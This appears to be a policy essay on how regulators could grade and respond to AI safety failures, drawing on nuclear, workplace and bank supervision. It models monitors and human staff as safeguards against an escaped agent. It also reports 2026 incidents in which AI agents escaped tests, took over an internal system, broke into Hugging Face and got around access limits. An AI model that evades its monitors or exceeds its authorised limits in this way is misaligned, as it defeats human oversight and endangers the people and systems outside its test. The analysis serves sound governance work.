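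The grade depends on how long a fault lasted as well as how dangerous it was. Suppose a broken backup pump raises the chance of core damage by 12 in 100,000 a year. If the pump stays broken for three months, the fault adds a quarter of that, or 3 in 100,000, and the finding is yellow. If the operator repairs it after a week, the fault adds about 2 in a million, which is white, and after three days just under 1 in a million, which is green. An AI regulator could likewise grade a three-month monitor outage much more severely than one that lasted an afternoon.

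An NRC inspector makes the first assessment. If the finding looks worse than green, a panel of officials chooses a preliminary colour, which the operator can dispute in writing or at a public conference before the panel decides. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days, but by then a frontier developer might have replaced the model. An AI regulator would need a provisional grade much sooner, even if it had to revise that grade later.

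NRC officials consider the calculated figure along with other evidence, an approach the agency calls "risk-informed". The agency has a separate procedure for findings that it can only grade qualitatively.

### Scoring events when nobody was at fault

The colours apply only to problems that an operator caused by performing badly. The NRC also runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which scores dangerous events regardless of fault.

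In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation at first, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted. A review group had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1978 to analyse possible accident precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The NRC set up a programme to do this after the Three Mile Island accident.

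Analysts start with a computer model of the plant that has a failure probability for each important part. They mark whatever failed as failed, leave the other parts at their usual probabilities, and calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too. If the event was a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but no disturbance occurred, the result is how much the broken equipment raised the probability of core damage while it was out of action.

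The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least 1 in a million. It calls an event "important" if the probability is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). They identified ten precursors that year, including one for which the plant had filed no report. Over the previous ten years there were 74, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a regulator that only counted incidents would have missed.

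The same report shows why it helps to score danger separately from blame. An emergency diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, and the NRC initially graded the finding as worse than green. It then concluded that the operator's performance had not caused the failure, so the finding no longer had a colour. The precursor analysts still calculated that the failure had added 10 in a million to the chance of core damage at one reactor and 5 in a million at the other. An AI developer might follow every rule and still have a dangerous escape. A regulator that graded only breaches would have no record of how dangerous the escape was.

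Precursor scores also give the NRC some evidence about how well its oversight works. It found no rising trend in precursors over the decade and concluded that its oversight remained effective. That conclusion is a little too strong, since other factors may have kept precursors from increasing, but a regulator that counted only meltdowns would have had even less evidence.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

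For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the 95 US reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. This is good news only if inspectors have found the serious problems, and the 2002 case at Davis-Besse showed that they can badly miss one.

That March, workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor found a hole in its steel head. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks for years, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure. Later analysis suggested that it could have burst within about a year if the plant had kept running.

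The plant's emergency cooling might have failed after a burst, because debris could have clogged the sump that supplied its water and the high-pressure pumps also had a weakness. The NRC estimated that these faults together had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the threshold for a red finding. It classed the case as a significant precursor.

Before the discovery, the NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. GAO reported in 2004 that the agency had therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. There were signs of trouble, including filters that kept clogging with rust. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for a nozzle inspection, but they agreed to let it run until February. They based that decision partly on a risk estimate that GAO later found flawed and too low.

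The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* explains that, in theory, the colour system should detect declining performance before it becomes severe. It failed to do so at Davis-Besse because officials can grade only problems that somebody has found. The NRC settled on a red grade more than a year after workers found the hole.

The plant stayed shut for two years and got a new reactor head. The NRC ordered closer inspections of the heads at similar plants, and in 2006 it gave more weight in its oversight to safety culture (how an organisation and its staff treat safety). An AI regulator should take the earlier mistake as a warning against scrutinising a developer less because its past grades were good.

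### The risk gap

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees most workplaces, grades failures without exact probabilities. Under its Enforcement Management Model, an inspector first judges the actual risk by asking how badly someone could be hurt and whether that is probable, possible or remote. The inspector then judges what risk would remain if the employer did what the law requires. The difference is the "risk gap", which can be nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme. HSE uses a separate table for hazards that could injure many people at once.

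For example, a worker could easily lose a hand in an unguarded press. The guard that the law requires would make that injury very unlikely, though no less severe, so the gap in risk is large. If the guard is in place, there is no gap, even though some risk remains. The inspector doesn't need to know whether the press would have injured one worker in 50 or one in 500.

Using a risk gap for AI would have the advantage of penalising a developer for how far it had fallen short, rather than for working with a powerful model. But to measure the gap, an inspector has to know what the law requires, and few AI safeguards are as well established as a machine guard. The regulator could measure the developer against its own safety framework or against the best practice among its rivals. It would miss the gap if the framework were vague or if every developer shared the same bad practice.

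HSE's categories are also too coarse for catastrophes. If a missing safeguard raised the risk a thousandfold, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, an inspector might reasonably call both risks "remote" and find no gap. An AI version would need several more categories for low probabilities, which officials would struggle to define without numbers.

### An escaped agent

The NRC's calculation can be applied to an invented AI case. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and three safeguards remain. A monitor should cut its connection, but fails one time in ten. Staff on call should shut the agent down, but fail one time in five. Access controls should keep it out of other computers, but fail one time in twenty. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

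However, the staff may not know anything is wrong unless the monitor raises an alarm. In that case they always fail when the monitor does, and the chance that everything fails is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The risk is five times as high, although no single safeguard has become less reliable.

A regulator that received enough incident reports could work out which figure was more accurate. In 100 such escapes, about ten agents should get past the monitor. Only about two of those should also get past the staff if the safeguards are independent, but all ten should if the staff depend on the monitor. The regulator could see this difference without waiting for the access controls to fail too.

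The difference also matters more as escapes accumulate. If a developer had 80 escapes like this in a year, the chance that all the safeguards failed together in at least one of them would be about 8% on the first assumption and 33% on the second. Grading each escape separately would miss this cumulative risk, so the regulator should also grade the year's total.

Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe. An agent that gets past every safeguard might do nothing very harmful, as happened with Hugging Face in July. The NRC handles a similar problem by grading findings on core damage, which experts can define and model. An AI regulator could choose a comparable point, such as an agent running on outside computers that nobody can stop. It would need a different point for a model that helps people make weapons.

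The regulator would then have to justify its thresholds. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework defined a catastrophe by example, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that these numbers had no rigorous justification. She warned that a company could argue for a higher threshold to put its system in a lower risk category.

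The three failure probabilities are even harder to defend, because there are no accepted failure data for safeguards like these. American nuclear reactors, by contrast, have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years, according to Power Magazine, and operators repeatedly test parts such as diesel generators. AI safeguards are new, and developers change them often. A monitor that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's, and an agent may find a way around it that the tests didn't cover.

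Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three probabilities could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The highest figure is more than 700 times the lowest, while the NRC's white and yellow bands together cover only a factor of 100.

### Grading without failure data

The simplest alternative is to count how many independent safeguards would still have had to fail. An escape with three safeguards left is less serious than one with none. In the example, the monitor and the staff would count as one safeguard because the staff depend on the monitor, so the total would be two. Inspectors can check much of this by reading the design and switching off the monitor to see whether the staff notice.

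Counting safeguards treats strong and weak ones alike. Two that each fail half the time, independently, will both fail in one case out of four, while a single good one might fail in one out of a hundred. A developer could also add cheap safeguards to improve its grade. The regulator could discourage this by counting only safeguards that have recently passed a staged test with the current model.

Another option is structured expert judgement, which means asking experts for the missing probabilities and checking how good they are at estimating. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain only five answers out of ten is overconfident, so that expert's estimates get less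 weight. The NRC and the European Commission used a version of this method in the 1990s to study the consequences of nuclear accidents.

An AI regulator could test experts by asking them how many staged escapes a particular monitor had stopped, or how long testers had needed to break a model's safeguards. Their answers should at least expose those who are badly overconfident. However, experts who are good at predicting test results may be no better than anyone else at predicting catastrophes, and nobody can check whether they are. Many of the best-informed experts also work for developers, and would be helping to grade their employer or its rivals.

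*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that some AI catastrophes may be ones nobody has imagined. It takes as its model an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

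Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write an equally detailed story of an AI catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how much damage it would do, and update their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine these into an overall estimate, publish it with the story, and begin again with a new story. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. They expect the process to restrain panic as well as complacency, because a vague fear may look less likely once somebody has to set out each step.

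In one of their stories, a terrorist uses AI to choose a nerve agent, gets into a laboratory to make it, and spreads it on the New York subway. An enforcer could keep a set of such stories and check each new failure against them. If a developer's filter on dangerous chemistry questions stopped working, the enforcer could see which obstacles to such an attack remained and which of them the developer controlled.

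The procedure is less convincing as a way to estimate probabilities. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to assume the attack and estimate only its cost, so the exercise does not show that they can judge how likely an unprecedented event is. Underwriters have no more data on AI catastrophes than anyone else. Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more probable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. The process would also be slow for a regulator that needed to grade an escape within a week.

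Counting tested, independent safeguards seems the best of these methods for assigning a first grade, because officials can do it quickly and a developer can challenge specific facts. Scenarios would help officials decide what the safeguards should protect against. Expert estimates would be most useful in the few cases where two failures have the same count but one seems much worse.

### False precision

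Black and Baldwin warn that a score can make officials seem more certain than they are. That warning also applies to the 1-in-1,000 figure for the escaped agent, since every input was a guess. The NRC's risk estimate for Davis-Besse in 2001 was wrong despite decades of reactor data. An AI regulator would have far less data, and its staff might trust an estimate because it was the only one they had.

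As Phillips-Robins points out, though, officials who decline to state a probability are still relying on one, and leaving it unstated can hide disagreements. Two inspectors may both call a catastrophe "remote" when one means a 1% chance and the other means 20%. If they write down their numbers, they can see the difference and ask each other about it. A court can also examine a stated assumption, such as whether the staff depended on the monitor, more easily than a general impression that a failure was serious.

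The regulator should not base the grade on a single figure. If the plausible range runs from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37, the regulator should publish that range and the assumptions that make it so wide. It could then give the failure a broad grade, such as low, serious or critical, and explain what evidence would change it. A range that covers all three grades would be a good reason to order more tests.

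Developers can also bargain over the numbers. A company that disputes a grade can propose a slightly lower failure rate for each safeguard until the total falls below the threshold. Kasirzadeh points out that companies lacked accountability for putting a model in too low a risk category, and suggests linking their financial obligations to how accurately they classify it. A regulator could look for this bargaining by checking what share of findings end up just below the line for a more serious grade. In Gujarat, many false pollution readings were just below the legal limit. A similar cluster among AI findings would probably mean that developers are negotiating their grades down.

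## Deciding when to warn and when to order a stop

Once officials have graded a failure, they have to decide how long the developer may leave it unfixed. They can send a warning with a deadline or issue a corrective order that takes effect that day. A corrective order is a binding instruction to fix, restrict, suspend or withdraw something. The standard advice to regulators is to start with the warning. The reasoning is good, but part of it assumes that the regulator will get a second chance.

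### Why regulators start mildly

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that a regulator should cooperate with a firm at first, punish it if it cheats, and forgive it once it complies again. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had already recommended it after modelling regulation as a repeated game between a firm that wants low costs and an official who wants compliance.

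Braithwaite reached the same conclusion from studying coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, where he found that managers had mixed motives. Some cared only about money. Others spent a lot on their nursing home residents even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and the same manager could behave well one month and badly the next. Greedy managers will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, while one that punishes everyone insults conscientious managers, who may then do no more than the rules require. An inspector usually can't tell in advance which kind of manager they are dealing with, so it makes sense to ask first and see what happens.

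Asking also takes less time than punishing. A mining inspectorate that prefers to punish, Ayres and Braithwaite write, "will spend more time in court than in mines". Friendly inspectors also learn more from staff. During nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, a member of staff gave the team a useful tip on nearly every visit. An AI regulator would need such tips even more, because it depends heavily on insiders.

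Persuasion still needs a severe sanction behind it. Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He expected the other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat. His figures are impressions, but they illustrate how a sanction can be useful even if the regulator hardly ever uses it.

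A regulator's threats have to be believable. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will rarely dare to use it, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a range of sanctions, so that the regulator always has one it could plausibly carry out. An AI regulator that could only shut down a whole company would have the same problem. Its threats would be more believable if it could also suspend a single test, training run or product feature.

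### A game with a second round

An example shows why a mild start works for ordinary harms. Suppose a factory saves $1 million a quarter by leaving out a filter, and the pollution does $2 million of damage. An inspector visits every quarter and always notices when the filter is missing. She only gives a warning the first time, but if the factory broke the rule in the previous quarter, she imposes measures that cost it $3 million.

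| What the factory does over a year | Savings | Sanctions | Factory's net gain | Damage to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the filter throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it out in the first quarter only | $1m | $3m | −$2m | $2m |
| Leaves it out all year | $4m | $9m | −$5m | $8m |
| Leaves it out in the last quarter, then closes for good | $1m | 0 | $1m | $2m |

A factory that expects to stay in business does best by fitting the filter. Starting mildly costs the public at most $2 million for each factory that resists at first, and it spares the inspector a fight with the factories that would have fitted the filter when asked. The strategy depends on her noticing breaches, because factories would profit from cheating if she caught fewer than one in three.

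A factory that is about to close can get away with breaking the rules because the regulator will have no chance to punish it next quarter. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a purely profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once, such as a foreign company that commits a single customs offence. Frontier developers are different because they will deal with the same few officials for years.

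Now suppose that each quarter without the safeguard also carries a 1-in-4,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The factory's incentives are the same as before, so tit-for-tat should still bring it into line by the second quarter. But the first quarter now costs the public an average of $250 million on top of the pollution, so the regulator should be less willing to let that quarter pass.

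### When there may be no second round

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reviews criticisms of the enforcement pyramid, including that climbing it layer by layer may not be feasible when a regulator is controlling potentially catastrophic risks. In such cases, the paper says, "the appropriate reaction may be immediate resort to the higher levels". It does not say how an official would recognise such a case. A footnote gives the opposing argument that regulators should try persuasion first where possible, because firms comply more willingly with a regulator they think is fair.

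They also warn that it can be hard to return to milder measures after a severe sanction. The sanction may damage the working relationship that those measures depend on. An agency that oversees five to ten frontier developers and alienates one of them could lose a large share of what it knows about the industry.

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, argues that regulators should normally begin with dialogue, even when a company is flouting its duty to run a nuclear plant safely and thousands of lives are at risk. He allows officials to override this presumption only for "compelling reasons", which he does not define.

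Both sides would sometimes let a regulator go straight to a severe measure, but they differ over who has to make the case. Under Braithwaite's presumption, an official who is unsure should talk first, and an AI regulator will nearly always be unsure. Applied strictly, the presumption would let almost every developer keep operating while the discussion went on.

Braithwaite himself gives one good reason for stopping early. He thinks that when persuasion and penalties have both failed in business regulation, the most common cause may be that the managers don't know how to comply. The remedy is then to replace the managers or, if the whole company can't comply, to take away its licence. A developer that keeps losing control of its agents may mean well but not know how to contain them. A 90-day deadline won't help if nobody has invented a fix, so officials should ask at the start whether the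 developer can name one.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the regulator separates stopping a danger from punishing the firm. British workplace inspectors already do this. Under section 21 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which gives the employer at least 21 days to fix it. Under section 22, an inspector who thinks an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity immediately, without alleging that the employer broke the law. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force.

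Inspectors sometimes order a stop over a danger that turns out not to exist. In 2013 they served a prohibition notice on Chevron because they believed corrosion had weakened the stairs to the helideck on a North Sea platform. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Ltd* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could rely on the later tests to cancel the notice, even though the inspectors could not have known the results when they served it. This seems a sensible model for AI, because officials can act on what they know at the time and the developer can get the order lifted by showing that the danger was not there.

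An AI official could therefore order a developer to pause a set of agent tests while still speaking to it as a responsible company that has made a mistake, which is the approach at the bottom of the pyramid. The order would apply only to those tests.

### Ninety days or today

Suppose an inspector suspects that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent that broke out of a test. She can give the company 90 days to investigate and repair it, or she can stop the tests now. The expected loss from waiting is

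*q* × *p* × *t* × *L*,

where *q* is the chance that the breach is real, *p* is the yearly probability of catastrophe that a real breach would add, *t* is the waiting time in years, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

Suppose she thinks the breach is 50% likely to be real and, if real, would add a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Waiting 90 days, about a quarter of a year, then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.25 × $1 trillion, or $125 million. If the worst outcome were instead a $1 billion loss, roughly the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, the expected cost of waiting would be only $125,000.

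She then has to compare this with the cost of stopping. To use invented figures, suspending one programme of agent tests for 90 days might cost the developer $20 million in delays, while taking a popular model off the market for the same period might cost the company and its customers $10 billion. On the $1 trillion assumption, she should suspend the tests and leave the model on sale. Withdrawing the model would be worth the cost only if she thought the breach added about an 8% chance of catastrophe a year. On the $1 billion assumption, she should send the warning and let both the tests and the sales continue.

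The answer changes just as easily with the probability:

| Yearly probability of catastrophe added by the breach | Expected loss from waiting if a catastrophe costs $1 billion | Expected loss from waiting if a catastrophe costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,250 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $125,000 | $125 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1.25 million | $1.25 billion |

Reasonable people could choose almost any row of this table. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so nobody has measured how likely one is or how much harm it would do. By the rule of three, five developers would need 600 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that each one's yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. The formula can't settle the argument, but an official can use it to find the assumption her decision depends on, which is the one a developer would need to challenge.

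The probability that the breach is real is much easier to pin down than the other three quantities, because inspectors can stop the tests and check the monitoring by staging some escapes. Suppose a larger programme costs $2 million a day to suspend. A 90-day stop would cost $180 million, more than the $125 million expected loss from waiting, so the warning looks better. But a five-day stop to check the monitoring would cost only $10 million. If the monitoring works, the tests resume. If it doesn't, the breach is certain, and keeping the tests closed for another 85 days would cost $170 million, compared with an average of about $233 million for waiting. With an even chance of either result, this plan costs an average of $10 million plus half of $170 million, or $95 million, which is less than either the warning or the full stop. The average would be lower still if the developer fixed the monitoring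 before the 85 days were up.

This calculation assumes that a stop removes the danger entirely, but staff might move the work to another team, or a less careful rival might get ahead. Some people would also object to treating a small chance of an enormous, irreversible loss as no worse than its average loss. They might stop the programme even at a cost of $180 million, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. That choice is defensible in a single case, but if officials made it for every suspicion, the costs would add up quickly and developers would have good reason to stop telling them anything.

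Officials probably face more pressure to wait than to order a stop. In the example, the chance that waiting leads to a catastrophe is about 1 in 8,000, so an official who always waited would almost always seem to have been right. Stopping the tests would bring an angry call from the company the next morning. Bank supervisors in California had been under similar pressure before one of their banks failed in 2023.

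### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and its parent group's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank. After the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr.

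The review found that supervisors missed how vulnerable the bank was becoming and were slow to act on the problems they did know about. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank would cope if depositors withdrew their money, yet they continued to rate it satisfactory in that area. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They downgraded their rating of the bank's management in the summer of 2022 and began drafting an agreement that would require improvements, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed.

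On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. At the time it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

Each delay probably seemed reasonable at the time. The bank was growing and profitable, and supervisory staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. The supervisors were escalating over many months, but the run took two days. An AI regulator could also act too slowly if it spent a year moving from a letter to a meeting to a draft order when an AI agent could do the damage in a weekend.

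The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns one bank that failed. Other banks with many open findings have survived, and cracking down on all of them would have imposed a lot of unnecessary costs. The Fed was also reviewing its own work, though the review was critical. Still, an AI regulator could copy one useful measure from it by tracking how long each serious finding has been open and how often officials have extended the deadline. If the oldest findings are also the most serious, the regulator has stopped escalating.

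### Triggers that compel action

Congress had tried to solve this problem for banks three decades earlier. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many lost even more money. A 1991 law therefore introduced "prompt corrective action", under which regulators must respond when a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls below set levels.

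A bank whose total capital drops below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must produce a plan to restore it, and faces limits on its growth. The restrictions tighten as the ratio falls. If the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless they document why another action would work better. Supervisors can also act before a bank reaches these thresholds.

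None of this helped with Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than enough capital on paper. It had bought many long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Its losses on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, but the rules did not count them. GAO had already reported in 2011 that the triggers failed to prevent widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis. Capital tends to fall only after a bank is in serious trouble, so GAO recommended adding triggers that would respond sooner.

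AI regulators have no measure like capital, a single number that gets worse as a company approaches disaster. *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation* (Ford, 2011) uses a distinction from the regulation scholar Sharon Gilad that helps here. Some regulators know what a good outcome looks like and can set rules about outcomes. Others don't, but have a reasonable idea of what a good control system looks like and can set rules about that instead. An AI regulator is closer to the second position, because it can check whether a developer's monitoring was switched on but can't tell how near the developer is to a catastrophe.

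That suggests triggers like these, with thresholds that are only illustrations:

| Trigger | What stops | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks fewer than 80% of staged escapes, or nobody has tested it on the current model in the past 60 days | Agent tests that rely on the monitor | The developer tunes the monitor to the staged escapes |
| An agent takes control of a system outside its test | That programme of tests, until someone outside the team approves a restart | Staff avoid looking for escapes |
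| A serious finding is still open after its deadline | The activity it concerns | The developer closes findings on paper |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Training of more capable models on the same systems, until an outside check of their security | The developer never discovers the theft |

A missing test should count as a failed one, because otherwise a developer could avoid the first trigger by never testing. The second trigger might have made a difference in July 2026, when OpenAI repaired an internal system that its agents had taken over and restarted its hacking tests two days later. If a rule had required an outsider to approve the restart, the tests might not have been running when agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. But the outsider might also have approved the repairs, as OpenAI's own staff did.

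Triggers that fire too easily would do more harm than good. If OpenAI's 80 or more reported losses of control had all happened in one year, one would have occurred about every four and a half days, so a rule that stopped all testing for a week after each case would have stopped it all year. The developer would soon define "losing control" more narrowly. A better rule would ignore escapes that left several independent, recently tested safeguards in place. After other escapes, it would stop only the tests that shared the same weakness.

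Braithwaite (2015) would dislike even a good set of triggers. In *Responsive Excellence*, he asks who would want detailed rules to constrain a central bank that has to rescue the financial system. He criticises the American nuclear regulator of the Three Mile Island era for encouraging operators to follow rules like automatons when they should have been diagnosing what was wrong with their safety systems. The same could happen in AI if inspectors spent their time checking whether a score was 79% or 81%.

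His criticism is strongest against triggers that replace judgment. The bank version leaves supervisors free to act before a trigger fires, and to depart from the normal response afterwards if they explain why in writing. An AI regulator with similar rules would keep most of its discretion. It would mainly lose the ability to do nothing without having to say so. It should also expect its first triggers to be wrong, and change them when a serious failure occurs that none of them caught. A list of triggers covers only what somebody has already thought of, and Ford observes that the trouble in the financial crisis came from what regulators did not know.

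### What AI law lets officials do

Officials can choose between a warning and a stop only if the law allows both. The European Commission now has both powers for models on the EU market. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission can begin with informal talks and requests for information, then move to the stronger steps in Article 93 of the AI Act. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can also request that a developer comply with its documentation duties, or that it reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The strongest request it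 can make is that the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the measure is called a "request", a developer that refuses it risks a fine under Article 101. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission does not have to take the steps in order. It can immediately request withdrawal where this is "necessary and appropriate", which allows the sort of jump Baldwin and Black had in mind. A developer would argue in court that a milder measure would have been enough.

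The larger problem is that withdrawal and recall only affect models that are on the market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run or a company's internal use of its own model. The Commission could perhaps argue that pausing training is a way to reduce a systemic risk, but it would need to complete an evaluation first, and a court might not agree. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so the Commission could not have recalled it.

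American state laws give officials less power. California's SB 53 doesn't let any official suspend a model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban, and the amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mostly on disclosure and fines, as SB 53 does.

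| Law | Milder steps | Strongest step short of a penalty | Express power to stop training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Informal talks, structured dialogue, binding commitments | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model on the market | No |
| California's SB 53 | None set out in the law | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Requests for information | None | No |
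| UK Health and Safety at Work Act, for comparison | Advice, improvement notice | Prohibition notice | Yes, for any work activity it covers that risks serious personal injury |

A state can still ask a court for an order under older laws, as California has done in its case against OpenAI, but that is slow unless a judge acts before trial. The emergency shutdown powers that California's agencies recommended in November would fill part of the gap if legislators adopted them. They would be most useful if they covered training and internal tests, where most of the failures of 2026 happened, and if officials could apply them to a single activity.

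### When developers stop themselves

So far, only the developers are known to have halted frontier AI work over these failures. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

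The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

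The companies could begin these pauses as soon as they understood the problem, which is sooner than a regulator could have ordered them. The pauses also covered training and internal use, which no official in Brussels or California had an express power to stop. They weaken the argument that a stop is unthinkable in such a competitive industry. The cost of stopping is the only part of the warn-or-stop calculation that anyone has observed, so a regulator should ask both companies what their pauses cost.

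But a voluntary pause depends on the company deciding that it has a problem. OpenAI's long pauses came after the break-in at Hugging Face, and its staff had judged in June that an earlier alert did not require them to stop the test. Competition can also make a company less willing to pause. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026 to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its rivals. A regulator that could stop every developer with the same weakness would at least remove each company's fear of being the only one to stop.

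The company also decides when to resume training. In September OpenAI said it would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That judgment may well have been right, but OpenAI had also relied on its own judgment in July, and the agents soon got out again. A law could let the developer decide when to pause but require it to notify the regulator a few days before restarting, so that inspectors can test whether the new safeguards catch a staged escape.

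## Setting penalties and liability without a completed harm

A stop order protects the public from the day officials issue it, but the company keeps whatever it gained by ignoring the danger until then. If a stop order were the worst consequence, a developer could skip a safeguard and wait to see whether anyone noticed. A large enough penalty can remove that temptation, but officials have to justify its size to a court when no one has yet been harmed.

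### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against what they stand to lose. If *G* is the gain from a breach, *p* the chance of being caught and punished, and *F* the fine, a breach doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

For the developer that saved $50 million by leaving out a safeguard and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine therefore has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.1, or $500 million. But the saving may be the smaller part of the gain, because a developer that skips a safeguard might also release its model before a rival does. The table therefore includes a gain of $5 billion:

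| Chance of punishment | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain | Fine needed to deter a $5 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 50% | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 10% | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 2% | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |

Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs a government almost nothing, whereas catching more offenders costs money. This would favor catching very few companies and fining them enormous amounts if fines could rise without limit, but no company can pay more than it owns, and a judge may refuse to impose a $2.5 billion fine for one missing safeguard. An AI regulator also can't exceed the legal maximum, so once its fines reach that level, it can only improve deterrence by catching more breaches.

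The condition leaves out some costs to the company, such as lost customers and bad publicity, so a somewhat smaller fine might be enough. It also assumes that somebody made the calculation. The prospect of a fine won't deter a manager who never thought about the safeguard, though the company may be more careful after being fined.

### The maximum fines in AI law

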